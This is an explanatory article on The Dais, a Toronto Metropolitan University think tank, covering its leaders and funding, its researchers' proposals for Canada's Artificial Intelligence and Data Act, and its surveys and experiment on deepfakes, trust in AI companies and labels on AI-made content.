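# The Dais at Toronto Metropolitan University: its leaders and their work on AI policy

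## What is The Dais, and who leads its work on AI?

The Dais is a public policy and leadership think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University (TMU), formerly Ryerson University. It works on technology, education and democracy in Canada through policy research, public events such as the DemocracyXChange summit, and leadership courses. Its staff have advised Parliament on a bill to regulate private-sector artificial intelligence (AI) systems, surveyed Canadians on how much they trust AI, and studied its effects on firms and jobs. The name means a raised platform and, according to The Dais' *Media and Brand Toolkit*, is pronounced "DAY-es".

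Economists and policy analysts lower on the staff list than the executive directors have written most of The Dais's AI research, so a newspaper that cites "The Dais" on AI is usually citing one of these researchers. The executive directors came from Ontario politics, public service and policy consulting.

### The merger

The Dais formed in 2023 when two TMU bodies merged, the Brookfield Institute for Innovation + Entrepreneurship and the Leadership Lab, though it is often described as the Brookfield Institute under a new name. Its first head, Karim Bardeesy, came from the Leadership Lab.

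The Brookfield Institute dates from 2015. According to The Dais, a $16 million gift from Jack Cockwell and the Brookfield Partners Foundation made it possible. Its researchers used data to study what a shift to an innovation-driven economy would mean for Canadians. In his farewell letter, *So long, and thanks for everything*, Bardeesy (2025) named Sean Mullin as the institute's founder. The Leadership Lab followed in 2017, training people for public leadership and looking for ways to rebuild trust in institutions. Bardeesy co-founded it with the backing of the university's president, Mohamed Lachemi, and in his letter he thanked Shoaib Ahmed and Sam Andrey for helping to launch and grow it.

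TMU publicly launched the merged organisation in the last week of April 2023, in front of more than 400 people at Wonk Prom, the afterparty of an annual dinner held by the Public Policy Forum, another Canadian think tank. In TMU's *New public policy and leadership institute officially launches at TMU* (2023), Bardeesy cited "runaway technology that's creating new winners and losers" as a reason for the new organisation. The technology programme aimed from the start to spread prosperity through innovation and to see that Canada uses technology responsibly.

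The AI work drew on staff from both organizations in the merger. The Brookfield Institute brought economists who already studied technology and the labour market. Policy researchers interested in regulation, security and digital rights came from the Leadership Lab. They included Andrey, who had been the Lab's director of policy and research, and Nour Abdelaal, an analyst of technology and cybersecurity policy.

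Some of the early AI work appeared under a third name, the Cybersecure Policy Exchange, a technology policy programme at TMU that later became part of The Dais. In 2022 it co-published a report on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), the federal government's proposed law on private-sector AI. Michael Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor who follows Canadian technology legislation, described the report as a joint effort between the programme's researchers and others, and said that one author, Christelle Tessono, was then at Princeton University. Tessono later listed her co-authors for a parliamentary committee as Yuan Stevens, Sonja Solomun, Supriya Dwivedi, Momin Malik and Andrey. The report is not strictly a Dais publication, because The Dais did not yet exist, but Andrey was already at TMU and Tessono joined the think tank afterwards.

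### The executive directors

Bardeesy took charge of the Brookfield Institute in January 2023, on top of his existing duties, according to The Dais's April 2024 staff page. He was a founder of the Leadership Lab and was now also running the institute that Mullin had founded. The merger in spring 2023 made the arrangement formal.

He had been executive director of policy for two Liberal premiers of Ontario, Dalton McGuinty and Kathleen Wynne, and then Wynne's deputy principal secretary. He had also written editorials and business news for *The Globe and Mail* and a policy column for the *Toronto Star*. He holds a bachelor's degree from McGill University and a master's in public policy from Harvard. In 2022, while at TMU, he ran unsuccessfully for the Ontario legislature in the Toronto district of Parkdale—High Park.

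At the end of March 2025, The Dais told its newsletter subscribers that Bardeesy would take five weeks' leave to run in the federal election, his second attempt at office, and that André Côté would be acting executive director. Bardeesy won the seat of Taiaiako'n—Parkdale—High Park for the Liberals on 28 April and left the university in the second week of May.

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney then made Karim Bardeesy parliamentary secretary to the Minister of Industry, a post in which a member of Parliament supports a cabinet minister without being one. His first term ran from 4 June 2025 to 28 May 2026 and his second began the next day, according to the House of Commons *Roles* page, which still listed him in the post in August 2026. Bardeesy describes the job on his website as a matter of innovation, economic growth and opportunity.

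This job gives Bardeesy no formal responsibility for AI policy. Carney's government has a separate Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, whose parliamentary secretary is Taleeb Noormohamed, according to the Prime Minister's published list. But since 13 June 2025 Bardeesy has sat on one of the committees where members of Parliament examine AI policy, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU), which studied AIDA in the previous Parliament. He joined its subcommittee on agenda and procedure three days later.

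Côté, his successor, had been at The Dais since it began. As director of policy and research, he oversaw all of its policy work, and he also headed its Secure and Responsible Tech Policy Program. Earlier, he had worked on digital government services and advised Ontario's deputy premier, who was also the minister of advanced education and skills development. Outside government, he was chief operating and strategy officer of NEXT Canada, a non-profit start-up incubator, and wrote for the Public Policy Forum and a University of Toronto institute on cities. He studied at Queen's University and has a master's in public policy from the University of Toronto's Munk School. His listed expertise includes responsible technology, cybersecurity, higher education and workforce policy, so AI is only part of his field.

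Sources differ on whether Côté is still interim executive director. The Dais (2025) gave him that title in May 2025, but by the end of the year Côté (2025) signed *Happy HoliDais*, a letter to supporters, as "Executive Director". The toolkit for journalists still listed him as interim in March 2026. In May 2026, the biography *André R Côté* on the site of EdCan, a Canadian education network, called him executive director, while *André Côté*, on the site of the technology policy magazine Tech Policy Press, called him interim executive director. LOMA's *André Côté*, a 2026 conference profile, gives his title as executive director.

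The letter is the strongest evidence because it is dated and signed by him, whereas the older title appears on biography pages, which organisations often forget to update. He most likely gained the full title between May and December 2025.

### The people behind the AI research

Five other people matter for the AI work. Each date below comes from the latest page that shows the person in their post.

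| Person | Post at The Dais | Latest date | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Andrey | Managing director | July 2024 | Science degree, University of Waterloo |
| Viet Vu | Manager of economic research | March 2026 | Master's in economics, London School of Economics |
| Angus Lockhart | Senior policy analyst | March 2026 | Master's in political science, Simon Fraser University |
| Christelle Tessono | Policy and research assistant | March 2026 | Political science degree, McGill University; graduate study at the University of Toronto |
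| Jake Hirsch-Allen | Director of partnerships | Undated notice, after May 2025 | Law |

Andrey was the second most senior person at The Dais in its first years. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Sam Andrey* describes his job as coordinating the policy, leadership and operations teams. He also taught public policy at TMU and at George Brown College. His background is more in education than in technology. He had been chief of staff to Ontario's minister of education, policy manager of the province's student aid programme, and head of an alliance of undergraduate student unions. He came to AI through the Leadership Lab's policy research, co-wrote the 2022 report, and gave evidence to Parliament on AIDA.

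It is less clear where Andrey works now. The toolkit's March 2026 list of experts does not include him. He may have left, or he may be on leave, since Bardeesy wrote in his farewell letter that some directors were on year-long leaves but did not name them.

Vu leads the economic research. He previously worked at the Brookfield Institute on technology workers, digital skills, scale-ups (young, fast-growing companies), and how technology changes the Canadian labour market. That history helps explain why the think tank's economic work on AI concentrates on occupations and businesses. In April 2024 his colleagues included Vivian Li, a senior economist who came from economic consulting and studies labour markets in the technology sector.

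Lockhart studies why public and private organisations do or don't adopt new technology, including AI, and what governments can do to speed up adoption. He came from market research and public affairs, where he studied how Canadians' views relate to their behaviour.

Tessono approaches AI through rights and regulation. She worked for two members of Parliament through a non-partisan internship programme, then spent two years as an Emerging Scholar at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. She has written on facial recognition, gig work and political advertising on social media, and is particularly interested in the relationship between racial inequality and digital technology. In an April 2024 interview in The Markup, *Why Governments Need to Take a More Active Role in Regulating AI*, she said that she had focused on AI governance in Canada for the past couple of years.

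Christelle Tessono's title was junior for someone who had testified before a parliamentary committee. She also belonged to Right2YourFace, a coalition concerned with facial recognition. The Dais still had a staff page for her, *Christelle Tessono*, in March 2026. By August, her biography at Tech Policy Press, a magazine she writes for, described her as a technology policy researcher and graduate student and did not mention The Dais (Tech Policy Press, *Christelle Tessono*). She may have left in between, though contributors often leave a part-time job out of a short biography.

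Lockhart starts by asking how to get more organisations to use AI, and Tessono by asking how that use affects people. The Dais supports both kinds of work, in line with its stated aim of "adopting new technology to grow our economy and governing it responsibly". The two aims can coexist, but faster adoption requires training, incentives and money, while responsible use requires law and someone to enforce it.

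Hirsch-Allen's job is to find partners for this work. He previously ran LinkedIn Learning's business with Canadian colleges and universities, co-founded the coding school Lighthouse Labs, and practised intellectual property and international criminal law. He was already a senior fellow when he took the post. He also advises investors, public sector leaders and start-ups on responsible technology and AI governance. The Dais' *Announcing our Director of Partnerships* lists AI and the innovation economy first among the areas in which he was to build partnerships, ahead of children's use of technology and the renewal of democracy.

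### Money and independence

The Dais says that only about 14 percent of its revenue comes from TMU. It has to raise the rest from outside, so partnerships matter a good deal. TMU also houses The Dais and provides some supervision through the Office of Zone Learning, which oversees the university's ten innovation zones.

The think tank has published the terms on which it takes money. A funder must:

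- leave editorial control with The Dais;
- allow it to remain non-partisan;
- support work that does not "solely serve the commercial interests of a particular funder".

The Dais refuses money from political parties and from organisations with an explicit party affiliation. It also turns down funders that would restrict its research or recommendations, or whose name could damage its reputation or the university's. Staff review each funder, and The Dais promises to name all financial supporters on each project's material.

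The promise of editorial control is the most valuable of these terms because it covers a report's conclusions. The commercial test is weaker than it looks, because the word "solely" allows research that serves both a funder's business and the public, as a study of AI adoption funded by a company that sells AI tools might. Editorial control also doesn't determine which subjects are studied. An organisation that relies largely on outside contributions will tend to study what funders are willing to pay for, even if no funder changes the text. The Dais discloses funding project by project, so a reader who wants to know who funded a finding on AI has to check the credits of that report.

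The Dais' advisory board also has a link to the original donor. The advisers listed in October 2026 included Sachin Shah, chief executive of Brookfield's insurance business and a former chair of the Brookfield Institute's advisory board; Elizabeth Dowdeswell, a former lieutenant governor of Ontario; and Willa Black, a former vice-president of Cisco Canada. The Dais' *Advisory Board* describes the board's role as giving strategic advice and guidance, including on new partnerships. This gives people from business a regular say in the organisation's direction, though not control over its research.

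The funding rules keep out party money but do not cover the political careers of the staff. Bardeesy, Côté and Andrey had all worked for Ontario premiers or ministers before they came to TMU. That experience is useful to a think tank that wants governments to act on its research, but it also means that The Dais's claim to be non-partisan depends as much on how its staff conduct themselves as on who pays them. Bardeesy's leave of absence during the 2025 campaign was one way of keeping his political and think tank roles separate.

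## What did its researchers want changed in Canada's proposed AI law?

Researchers at The Dais wanted AIDA to cover more AI systems and more kinds of harm. They also wanted legal rules for the government's use of AI and a regulator that did not answer to the industry minister. They made this case in a 2022 report, a 2023 submission and two appearances before INDU, the House of Commons industry committee. They differed on whether Parliament should amend the bill or remove AIDA from it and consult the public first.

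### How the bill would have worked

The federal government introduced AIDA on 16 June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, alongside a new private-sector privacy law and a tribunal for privacy appeals. According to *Federal government proposes new law to regulate*, a summary by the law firm Blakes, AIDA would have created obligations for "high-impact" AI systems, which the government had yet to define. Companies responsible for these systems would have had to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output. According to another law firm, BLG (2022), they would also have had to tell the minister about any material injury, property damage or economic loss that a system caused or was likely to cause. Much of the detail would have come later, in regulations.

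The minister responsible for Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), then François-Philippe Champagne, would enforce the law. He could delegate this work to an AI and data commissioner, but he would choose the commissioner, who would be a senior official in his own department. If he had reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the law, he could order an audit. The company could do the audit itself or hire an auditor at its own expense.

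### The 2022 report and the 2023 roundtable

The first response, *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights* (Tessono, Stevens and colleagues, 2022), came in November 2022 from Christelle Tessono, Sam Andrey and four co-authors at TMU, McGill and Princeton. They objected that ISED had drafted AIDA without consulting the public, though it had recently held consultations on quantum technology and bankruptcy rules. The only AIDA consultation they knew of was with the government's own AI advisory council, and they could find no public record of it.

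They also found that the two halves of Bill C-27 defined AI differently. The privacy law covered systems that assist or replace human judgment, while AIDA covered systems that process data at least partly autonomously, and each law listed its own techniques. A person might therefore have a remedy under one law but not the other, and a company might escape regulation by arguing that its software used an unlisted technique. The researchers proposed a single definition based on what a system produces, such as predictions, recommendations and decisions.

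Tessono and colleagues wanted an independent body to set the rules for choosing and paying AI auditors. They cited a two-year study of environmental inspections, which found that auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the firm they inspected. They suggested that the Privacy Commissioner could do the job with stronger powers, or that Parliament could create a new tribunal or expand the privacy tribunal already in the bill.

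In October 2023 The Dais and McGill's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy brought together more than 30 people from universities, civil society and industry to test these ideas. Participants included the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, the digital rights group OpenMedia and the Council of Canadian Innovators, a business group. The two institutes then wrote The Dais' *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023), which the participants did not necessarily endorse. The submission has no individual byline, though Andrey told INDU that Tessono had led the TMU team.

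### Five concerns

The submission first addresses the act's failure to define a high-impact system, which left companies and the public unable to tell whom the law would bind. The two institutes wanted the act to list the factors that make a system high-impact, name a minimum set of such systems, and let the government add others by regulation. One factor would be whether existing regulators already dealt with the risk. Champagne had already outlined his own list, which the institutes considered better than leaving businesses to classify themselves. But roundtable participants feared that the list was so specific that it would miss systems used in immigration and financial services. They also objected that it would only regulate software that claims to read a person's state of mind from biometric data. Researchers had debunked the practice as pseudoscience, and the institutes thought the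 law should prohibit it.

AIDA also put few duties on systems that were not classed as high-impact, and the institutes wanted basic transparency and accountability rules for these. They argued that risk depends on how people use a system, and that regulators will always take time to discover what a new one does. They also wanted outright bans on some uses, such as social scoring by public authorities and systems that exploit children or disabled people. Their model was the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, which sorted systems into four levels of risk. The institutes warned against burdening small firms with reporting, but they did not work out how light the rules for lower-risk systems should be, which would have been the main question for a small company.

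The exemption for public bodies was harder to fix. AIDA rested on the federal power over trade and commerce, and it left out federal departments, the military and the intelligence agencies. A government directive on automated decisions covered some departments, but it didn't apply to internal uses such as hiring and wasn't legally enforceable. In 2022 Tessono and colleagues saw no legal or constitutional reason to exempt federal institutions and wanted AIDA to cover them. A year later the institutes acknowledged AIDA's private-sector scope and called for legislation on public-sector AI, a more realistic request, though no such bill existed.

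Facial recognition shows what the exemption meant in practice. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police had unlawfully used a service from Clearview AI, a company that matches faces against photographs collected from the web. AIDA might have applied to Clearview as a seller, but it would not have governed the police force's decision to run a search or what officers did to check a match before acting on it. Tessono later gave INDU an immigration example, recorded in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #111 for Industry, Science and Technology*. She said facial recognition had misidentified six Black people in Canada, who lost their refugee status as a result. AIDA would have put no duty on the officials who relied on those matches.

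The submission's fourth concern was that AIDA defined harm as something that happens to an individual. In the same example, one refugee claimant can rarely prove that a system is worse at recognising Black faces, because the pattern appears only across many cases. The Dais and its partner proposed that the definition also cover harm to groups and communities, wording that the government's own directive already used. They were also thinking of election interference, where the damage to any single voter may be too small to measure. Participants admitted that group harm can be difficult to establish, and the submission offers no test for it.

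The last concern was the commissioner, who would have policed the AI industry but been chosen by a minister who promotes it. Roundtable participants called this "the most glaring travesty" of the bill. The institutes preferred an appointment by Parliament, as with the Auditor General. Failing that, they would accept one by the Governor in Council, which in practice means the cabinet, as with the Commissioner of Competition. They also wanted the public to be able to complain to the commissioner, who could then audit a company before anything had gone wrong. This concern was the best supported of the five because it required no new theory of harm and Canada already had regulators appointed in both ways.

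### Amend the bill or take it out?

Andrey testified to INDU on 2 November 2023, before the committee had received the submission. In his opening statement, he raised three of its points: harm to groups, the commissioner's independence and the exemption for government. He also said that only about 4 percent of Canadian businesses used AI, and that more would do so under responsible rules.

A Bloc Québécois member, Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay, then quoted a report The Dais had published a month earlier, in which only 2 percent of companies cited security or privacy concerns and even fewer cited legal obstacles. Andrey replied that small firms without lawyers need some assurance that the AI they buy is safe. The figures gave little support to the idea that regulation would raise adoption much, though Andrey may be right about small firms, and a firm that has never considered AI will not complain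 about the law.

Andrey gave AIDA "maybe a three" out of ten when asked to rate it, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2023). He called it well intended and focused on how to improve it. Most of the other witnesses rated it lower. Tim McSorley of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group gave it a two and wanted the government to withdraw it. Matthew Hatfield of OpenMedia, who had attended the roundtable, wanted AIDA separated from Bill C-27 for a full public consultation. The Public Interest Advocacy Centre, a consumer group, wanted Parliament to reject the whole bill.

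Tessono took the tougher position when she testified on 14 February 2024. She appeared as an individual, not on behalf of The Dais, and based her remarks on the 2022 report. She recommended taking AIDA out of Bill C-27 and improving it through careful review and public consultation. She pointed out that the government had promised to develop laws affecting Indigenous rights together with Indigenous peoples, and had not done so with AIDA. She also wanted a parliamentary committee to hold regular public hearings on the act, starting a year after it took effect, and wanted the minister to be required to respond within 90 days.

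Tessono, though, asked for less than her colleagues on the commissioner's appointment. She proposed that the Governor in Council make it, which was the submission's fallback. Her main concern was the commissioner's powers, including the power to fine companies and recall systems that broke the law. When the Liberal member Ryan Turnbull argued that the bill already required a person's express consent for the use of biometric data, she answered that a right is worth little if each person has to defend it alone. She had contested a use of her own data while at Princeton and found it exhausting, even with a researcher's knowledge and resources.

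Some influential people wanted to start again. Jim Balsillie, the former co-chief executive of the company behind BlackBerry, testified beside Tessono and called for "a complete restart", with ISED no longer drafting alone. He too wanted an independent commissioner and wider attention to group harms, and differed from The Dais mainly in doubting that amendments could rescue the bill. Ana Brandusescu, an AI governance researcher at McGill, had told the committee in December that promoting AI and regulating it are often incompatible jobs, and she cited Tessono on the lack of consultation (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, 2023). She and Renée Sieber had also submitted a written brief titled "A missed opportunity for shared prosperity".

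McSorley made the most practical argument for delay. The minister did not expect to finish AIDA's regulations before 2025, so the government could use that time to consult and redraft the bill. Champagne answered that failing to pass AIDA would leave AI unregulated in Canada for many more years. A pause might not have slowed the rules much if the government had used it well, but a later government would not have been obliged to bring the bill back.

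Businesses mostly wanted clearer and narrower duties. AI developers worried about being held responsible for how customers used the systems they bought. In a letter to the committee (Canada Commons, *Standing Committee on Industry and Technology*, 2024), industry representatives objected to the amended definition of high impact and to the word "services" in one of its classes. But Alexandre Shee, an executive at a multinational AI company, told INDU to pass the act and extend it to the collection and labelling of data. The roundtable had raised the related problem of working conditions for people who label data and moderate violent content.

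People also disagreed about how closely Canada should follow Europe. The Conservative member Brad Vis wondered whether Canada needed AIDA at all, or whether each department could regulate AI in its own field, as he understood the White House to have asked of American agencies. Tessono replied that Canadian departments lacked the power of a body like the US Federal Trade Commission to issue orders and fines. This addressed enforcement, but not the underlying worry that AIDA gave ISED very broad powers to write the rules later. In *Government proposals to amend AIDA*, the lawyer Sookman (2023) saw a structural defect in the role the bill left to Parliament, and thought the minister's October letter did little to fix it. The submission would not have fixed it entirely either, because it also let the government add systems to the list by regulation.

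### What the minister changed

Champagne sent INDU the full text of his amendments on 28 November 2023. They met some of the submission's requests and left others alone.

| Concern | Request in the submission | Minister's amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined scope | Factors and a minimum list, open to additions | Seven classes of use, which cabinet could change under set criteria |
| Lower-impact systems and bans | Basic duties for all; bans on the worst uses | A duty to tell people when they might mistake an AI system for a person; new rules for general-purpose systems; no bans on the practices named in the submission |
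| Public bodies | Legislation on government use | Government use still exempt, but private suppliers to police, courts and health authorities covered |
| Group harm | A wider definition of harm | Social harms considered when changing the list; biased output still defined by its effect on an individual |
| Commissioner | Independence, public complaints and pre-emptive audits | Stronger powers to investigate and audit, but still inside ISED |

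The seven classes were employment, access to services, biometrics, online content, health care and emergencies, courts and tribunals, and policing. A company selling facial recognition to a police force would now have had to assess it for bias and explain its proper use, but the force would still have had no duties under AIDA. Immigration did not get its own class, though the biometric class would probably have covered a face-matching product sold to the border agency.

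The commissioner gained the power to enter premises, test systems and demand to see how a company managed its risks. An audit still required reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken the law or was likely to. The minister could still order a company to fix a problem. Tessono told INDU in February that the new investigative powers were "far from enough".

The amended definition of AI dropped the list of techniques and referred to a system that makes inferences to generate "predictions, recommendations or decisions", almost exactly what Tessono and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. But Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) attributed the change to a new definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. The government would also have had to consider whether existing law already dealt with a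 class of systems before adding it, which resembles a factor in the submission. The department explained that stakeholders feared overlapping regulation, and it pointed to a similar clause in Canada's environmental law.

The submission also probably came too late to have played a large role. Champagne described his planned changes to INDU on 26 September 2023 and sent an outline on 3 October. Within days, Hemmadi (2023) reported in *Champagne pledges to spell out types of AI applications new law will cover* that the list would include health care, policing, justice and employment. The submission came a month later and commented on that outline. The 2022 report was early enough to have had an effect, but many other groups had asked for a clearer scope and a stronger commissioner, and ISED thanked stakeholders only in general terms. The evidence shows at most that Tessono, Andrey and their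 colleagues were among the many critics to whom the minister responded.

None of the changes became law. The House had approved Bill C-27 at second reading on 24 April 2023, according to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), but the bill was still before INDU when prorogation ended the parliamentary session on 6 January 2025. Any government bill that has not passed lapses at prorogation, so the proposed privacy law lapsed along with AIDA. OpenMedia had wanted to separate the two so that the committee could get on with privacy reform.

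## What have its surveys and experiments found about public trust in AI?

Researchers at The Dais have found that most Canadians see deepfakes online, that few trust OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and that about two-thirds want government to intervene in social media. Most of these figures come from the Survey of Online Harms in Canada, which Sam Andrey began leading at the Leadership Lab in 2019. The survey covers social media in general, and its main question about government does not mention AI. Angus Lockhart and Christelle Tessono also ran an experiment on whether labels help people deal with AI-made posts.

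### The online harms survey

The polling firm Pollara conducted the sixth edition two weeks after prorogation ended AIDA. According to Pollara's *The Dais (TMU) releases Sixth National Survey on Online Harms* (2025), it interviewed 2,502 residents aged 16 and over from 20 to 27 January 2025, and weighted the answers by age, gender, language and region to match the census. The Dais' *Survey of Online Harms in Canada 2025* (2025) dates the survey to February, but Pollara's exact dates are more likely to be right. In The Dais' newsletter *2025 Survey of Online Harms Finds that Canadians Want Action* (2025), André Côté credited the edition to Lockhart. The Dais does not appear to have published a 2026 edition.

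For the two previous editions, Pollara drew respondents from an online panel run by another firm, Leger. The federal government, whose role the survey asks about, supported both editions. Panel members have agreed to take surveys, and Leger recruits them by telephone, at public events, and through advertising and referrals. Drawing at random from such a panel does not produce a random sample of the population, and it misses people who are rarely online. Lockhart, Laghaei and Andrey (2024) note in *Survey of Online Harms in Canada 2024* that margins of error do not normally apply to such panels, but they give plus or minus 2 percentage points as a rough equivalent. A change of one or two points between editions is therefore weak evidence that opinion has shifted.

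| Measure | October 2022 | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2,022 | 2,501 | 2,502 |
| See deepfakes at least a few times a year | Not asked | 60% | 67% |
| See deepfakes at least a few times a week | Not asked | 23% | 30% |
| Low trust in X (formerly Twitter) | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| Low trust in TikTok | 50% | 55% | A majority |
| Government should intervene in platforms | About two-thirds | 68% | 69% |

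The deepfake question asked how often people saw synthetic images or videos of someone doing or saying things "that never actually happened". The increase from 60 to 67 percent is too large to be noise, but the answers depend on people identifying deepfakes correctly. People don't report the ones that fool them, and some respondents in 2024 described ordinary photographs that someone had edited by hand. Some of the increase may also come from more people learning the word "deepfake". When respondents to the 2025 survey described a recent example, 24 percent named a celebrity and 23 percent named a Canadian politician.

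The survey does not separate AI-made false news from other false news. Three-quarters of respondents in 2025 had seen news they immediately suspected was false, and 71 percent had believed something they later found to be false. The first figure is close to that in Statistics Canada's *Shifting perceptions of misinformation in Canada* (2026), where 80 percent of Canadians reported seeing news or information in 2025 that they suspected was misleading.

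### Trust in OpenAI

The researchers measured trust by asking people to rate companies from 1 to 9 on whether they would "act in the best interest of the public". Ratings of 1 to 3 counted as low trust and 7 to 9 as high. TikTok came last in 2025, with OpenAI and X just above it. Facebook's owner, Meta, and Ticketmaster were also in the bottom group. At most a fifth of respondents had high trust in any of these companies, but only X and TikTok had low ratings from about half or more.

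OpenAI scored poorly partly because it was new to many people. It first appeared on the list in 2024, when nearly a third of respondents could not rate it. Google, Microsoft and Apple, which also develop AI, scored well that year for large technology companies. OpenAI's score is therefore a poor guide to what Canadians think of AI as a technology.

People also use OpenAI's ChatGPT despite low trust. The share who ever use it rose from 24 percent in 2024 to 34 percent in 2025, and daily use rose from 4 to 7 percent. Among people under 30, 17 percent used it every day. People who got news from ChatGPT scored near the bottom on a test of eight true-or-false statements about common conspiracy theories and disinformation. The Dais acknowledged that the data could not show whether ChatGPT misled them or people already prone to misinformation were more likely to use it.

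### Support for government intervention

The 69 percent figure comes from a choice between two statements. One was that government should intervene to make online platforms act responsibly and reduce harmful content. The other was that "Government should not have a role in intervening in online platforms". This wording favours intervention, because few people oppose responsible behaviour and the alternative rules out any role. Someone who wanted only narrow rules against child abuse images, for example, would have to choose the first statement.

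*Survey of Online Harms in Canada* (Andrey, 2023) used the same pair of statements and found about the same level of support in October 2022. The researchers also asked people to weigh harmful speech against free expression, and whether government should deal with deliberate falsehoods. Only about half of respondents in 2025 chose the pro-regulation answer to all three questions, while about 15 percent rejected it each time. The rest gave mixed answers, so consistent support for regulation is lower than the headline figure suggests.

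The Dais sometimes presented these results more strongly than the data allowed. It titled a commentary *Calls for Government Action Grow as Online Harms Rise*, although its own report found that support for government action had held steady since 2022. The commentary also described falling trust in Meta and X, when only X had clearly lost trust over that period. And it said respondents wanted the federal government to act, although the question mentioned only "government".

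The survey's clearest finding on AI policy is that 82 percent of respondents in 2024 wanted platforms to label deepfakes and other synthetic media. Strong support for labels was 64 percent, up 4 points from 2022.

### The labelling experiment

Where platforms do label AI content, they mostly use a small line of text. Lockhart and Tessono (2025), in *Human or AI?*, tested whether such labels work. The Canadian Digital Media Research Network funded the study, and 2,472 people from Leger's panel took part between 20 September and 21 November 2024. They had to have a Facebook account and use the Chrome browser on a desktop computer. The experiment ran as follows:

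1. Participants installed a browser extension that copied the first 50 posts from their own Facebook feed.
2. They saw a mock version of that feed containing two AI-generated posts, one of them about the House of Commons.
3. Random assignment determined whether the AI posts had no label, a small disclaimer at the top, or a full-screen warning that hid each post until the participant removed it.
4. Participants scrolled through the feed as they normally would.
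5. They then answered questions about whether they remembered the posts, thought them accurate and would share them, and how well the labelling had told them that the content was AI-made.

| Result | No label | Small label | Full-screen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered the House of Commons post | 46% | No significant change | 39% |
| Remembered the other post | 67% | No significant change | 43% |
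| Called the labelling effective | 39% | 39% | 60% |
| Called the labelling ineffective | 37% | 39% | 21% |

The small label worked no better than no label. The full-screen warning reduced the number of people who saw the posts, by about a third for the second post. But among those who remembered a post, neither label significantly changed how many believed it or said they would share it. The warning would probably still reduce total sharing, because fewer people would see the posts.

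The ratings of effectiveness are hard to interpret. More than a third of the people who saw no label still called the labelling effective. Some may have found the posts obviously fake. The increase to 60 percent is still large and shows that people thought the warning was clear, but it doesn't show how many recognised the posts as AI-made.

The evidence on belief is also weaker than the evidence on visibility, because people had to choose to remove the warning to see the post, and those who did may have been more curious or more trusting than the rest. Comparing them with everyone who remembered an unlabelled post loses some of the benefit of random assignment. The experiment also had no group that saw a cover without any mention of AI, so people may have scrolled past the post because it was covered rather than because the warning mentioned AI.

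Other experiments have also found that labels have little effect. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested AI-written messages about public policies on 1,601 Americans, some of whom were told that an AI model had written the message they read. The messages moved opinion by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the label did not reduce the effect. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), Adena, Alabrese and colleagues gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or an AI image, with or without a credit or label. Demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little, and many participants could not remember where the picture had come from.

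Lockhart and Tessono also reported that 47 percent of their participants saw deepfakes at least weekly, double the figure from the 2024 survey. Public exposure probably had not doubled, since the national survey two months later found only 30 percent. The experiment's participants were Facebook users willing to install an extension, and they had just been looking at AI-made posts. Only 45 percent of them could correctly define a deepfake.

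### Can platforms be left to regulate themselves?

Lockhart and Tessono reviewed the platforms' practices as of early 2025. TikTok and YouTube relied on creators to declare their AI content, while Meta also used detection software. X and Bluesky did not label AI content, and no platform used the full-screen warning. Lockhart and Tessono concluded that self-regulation largely fails when people upload content to deceive, and that Canada needs a law requiring clearer disclosure.

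That review supports their conclusion better than the experiment does, because the experiment compared label designs, not voluntary rules with legal ones. Its results support regulation only if one assumes that platforms would not adopt a stronger label voluntarily and that a law would make them do so. The first assumption is reasonable, because a platform that earns money from attention has little reason to hide posts. The second depends on how the law is written. Lockhart and Tessono pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to ensure that their generative tools mark what they produce. But a Canadian law that simply required disclosure might let platforms comply by using the small label that had no effect.

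Even with bigger labels, platforms would still have to detect AI-made posts, because people who want to deceive others won't declare them. A full-screen warning would also cover harmless AI images, and users might learn to click through it. The wording may matter as much as the size. Lockhart and Tessono cited an experiment by Gruzd, Mai and Soares (2024) in which footnotes and blurred screens were about equally effective at reducing engagement with false posts about the war in Ukraine. Those labels were warnings about false claims, whereas "AI-generated" describes how a post was made, not whether it is true.

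### Young people's privacy

Children may be at risk from trusting AI too much. *(Gen)eration AI* (Kwok and Tessono, 2025) examines the privacy risks that generative AI poses to young people, especially at school and on social media. It draws on existing research and policy, expert interviews and case studies, and recommends safeguards for governments, technology companies, teachers and parents. In The Dais' news release, *Rising privacy, safety risks for kids, teens on AI platforms*, Tessono said that increasingly human-like systems made children and teenagers more vulnerable. The interviews were with experts, so the study is not evidence of what young people themselves think.

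### Do Canadians want a law on AI?

The Dais later cited its survey work in a submission on the national AI strategy, but the 69 percent figure is weak evidence of support for an AI law, because a person may want Facebook to remove hate speech and have no opinion on the job-screening software that AIDA would have regulated.

Some polls have asked about AI directly. Global News reported in *Canadian governments should regulate AI, 85% of Canadians say* that support for regulating AI was higher than support for intervening in platforms, even though many respondents said they were comfortable using AI. But favouring regulation in general is easy, and legislators can't tell from the 85% figure which rules people would accept. In July 2026, Strickland reported in *Majority of Canadians Asked in Recent Survey Skeptical of Artificial Intelligence* that most respondents to an Angus Reid poll were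 "deeply skeptical" of AI's long-term impact.

*Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, provides more detailed figures. Of 1,454 Canadians, 81 percent were concerned about chatbots exposing people to misinformation, 79 percent about privacy and 78 percent about mental health. Respondents held AI companies accountable for these risks. The data are separate from The Dais's own, but the centre partnered with The Dais on the 2023 submission on AIDA and also favours regulation.

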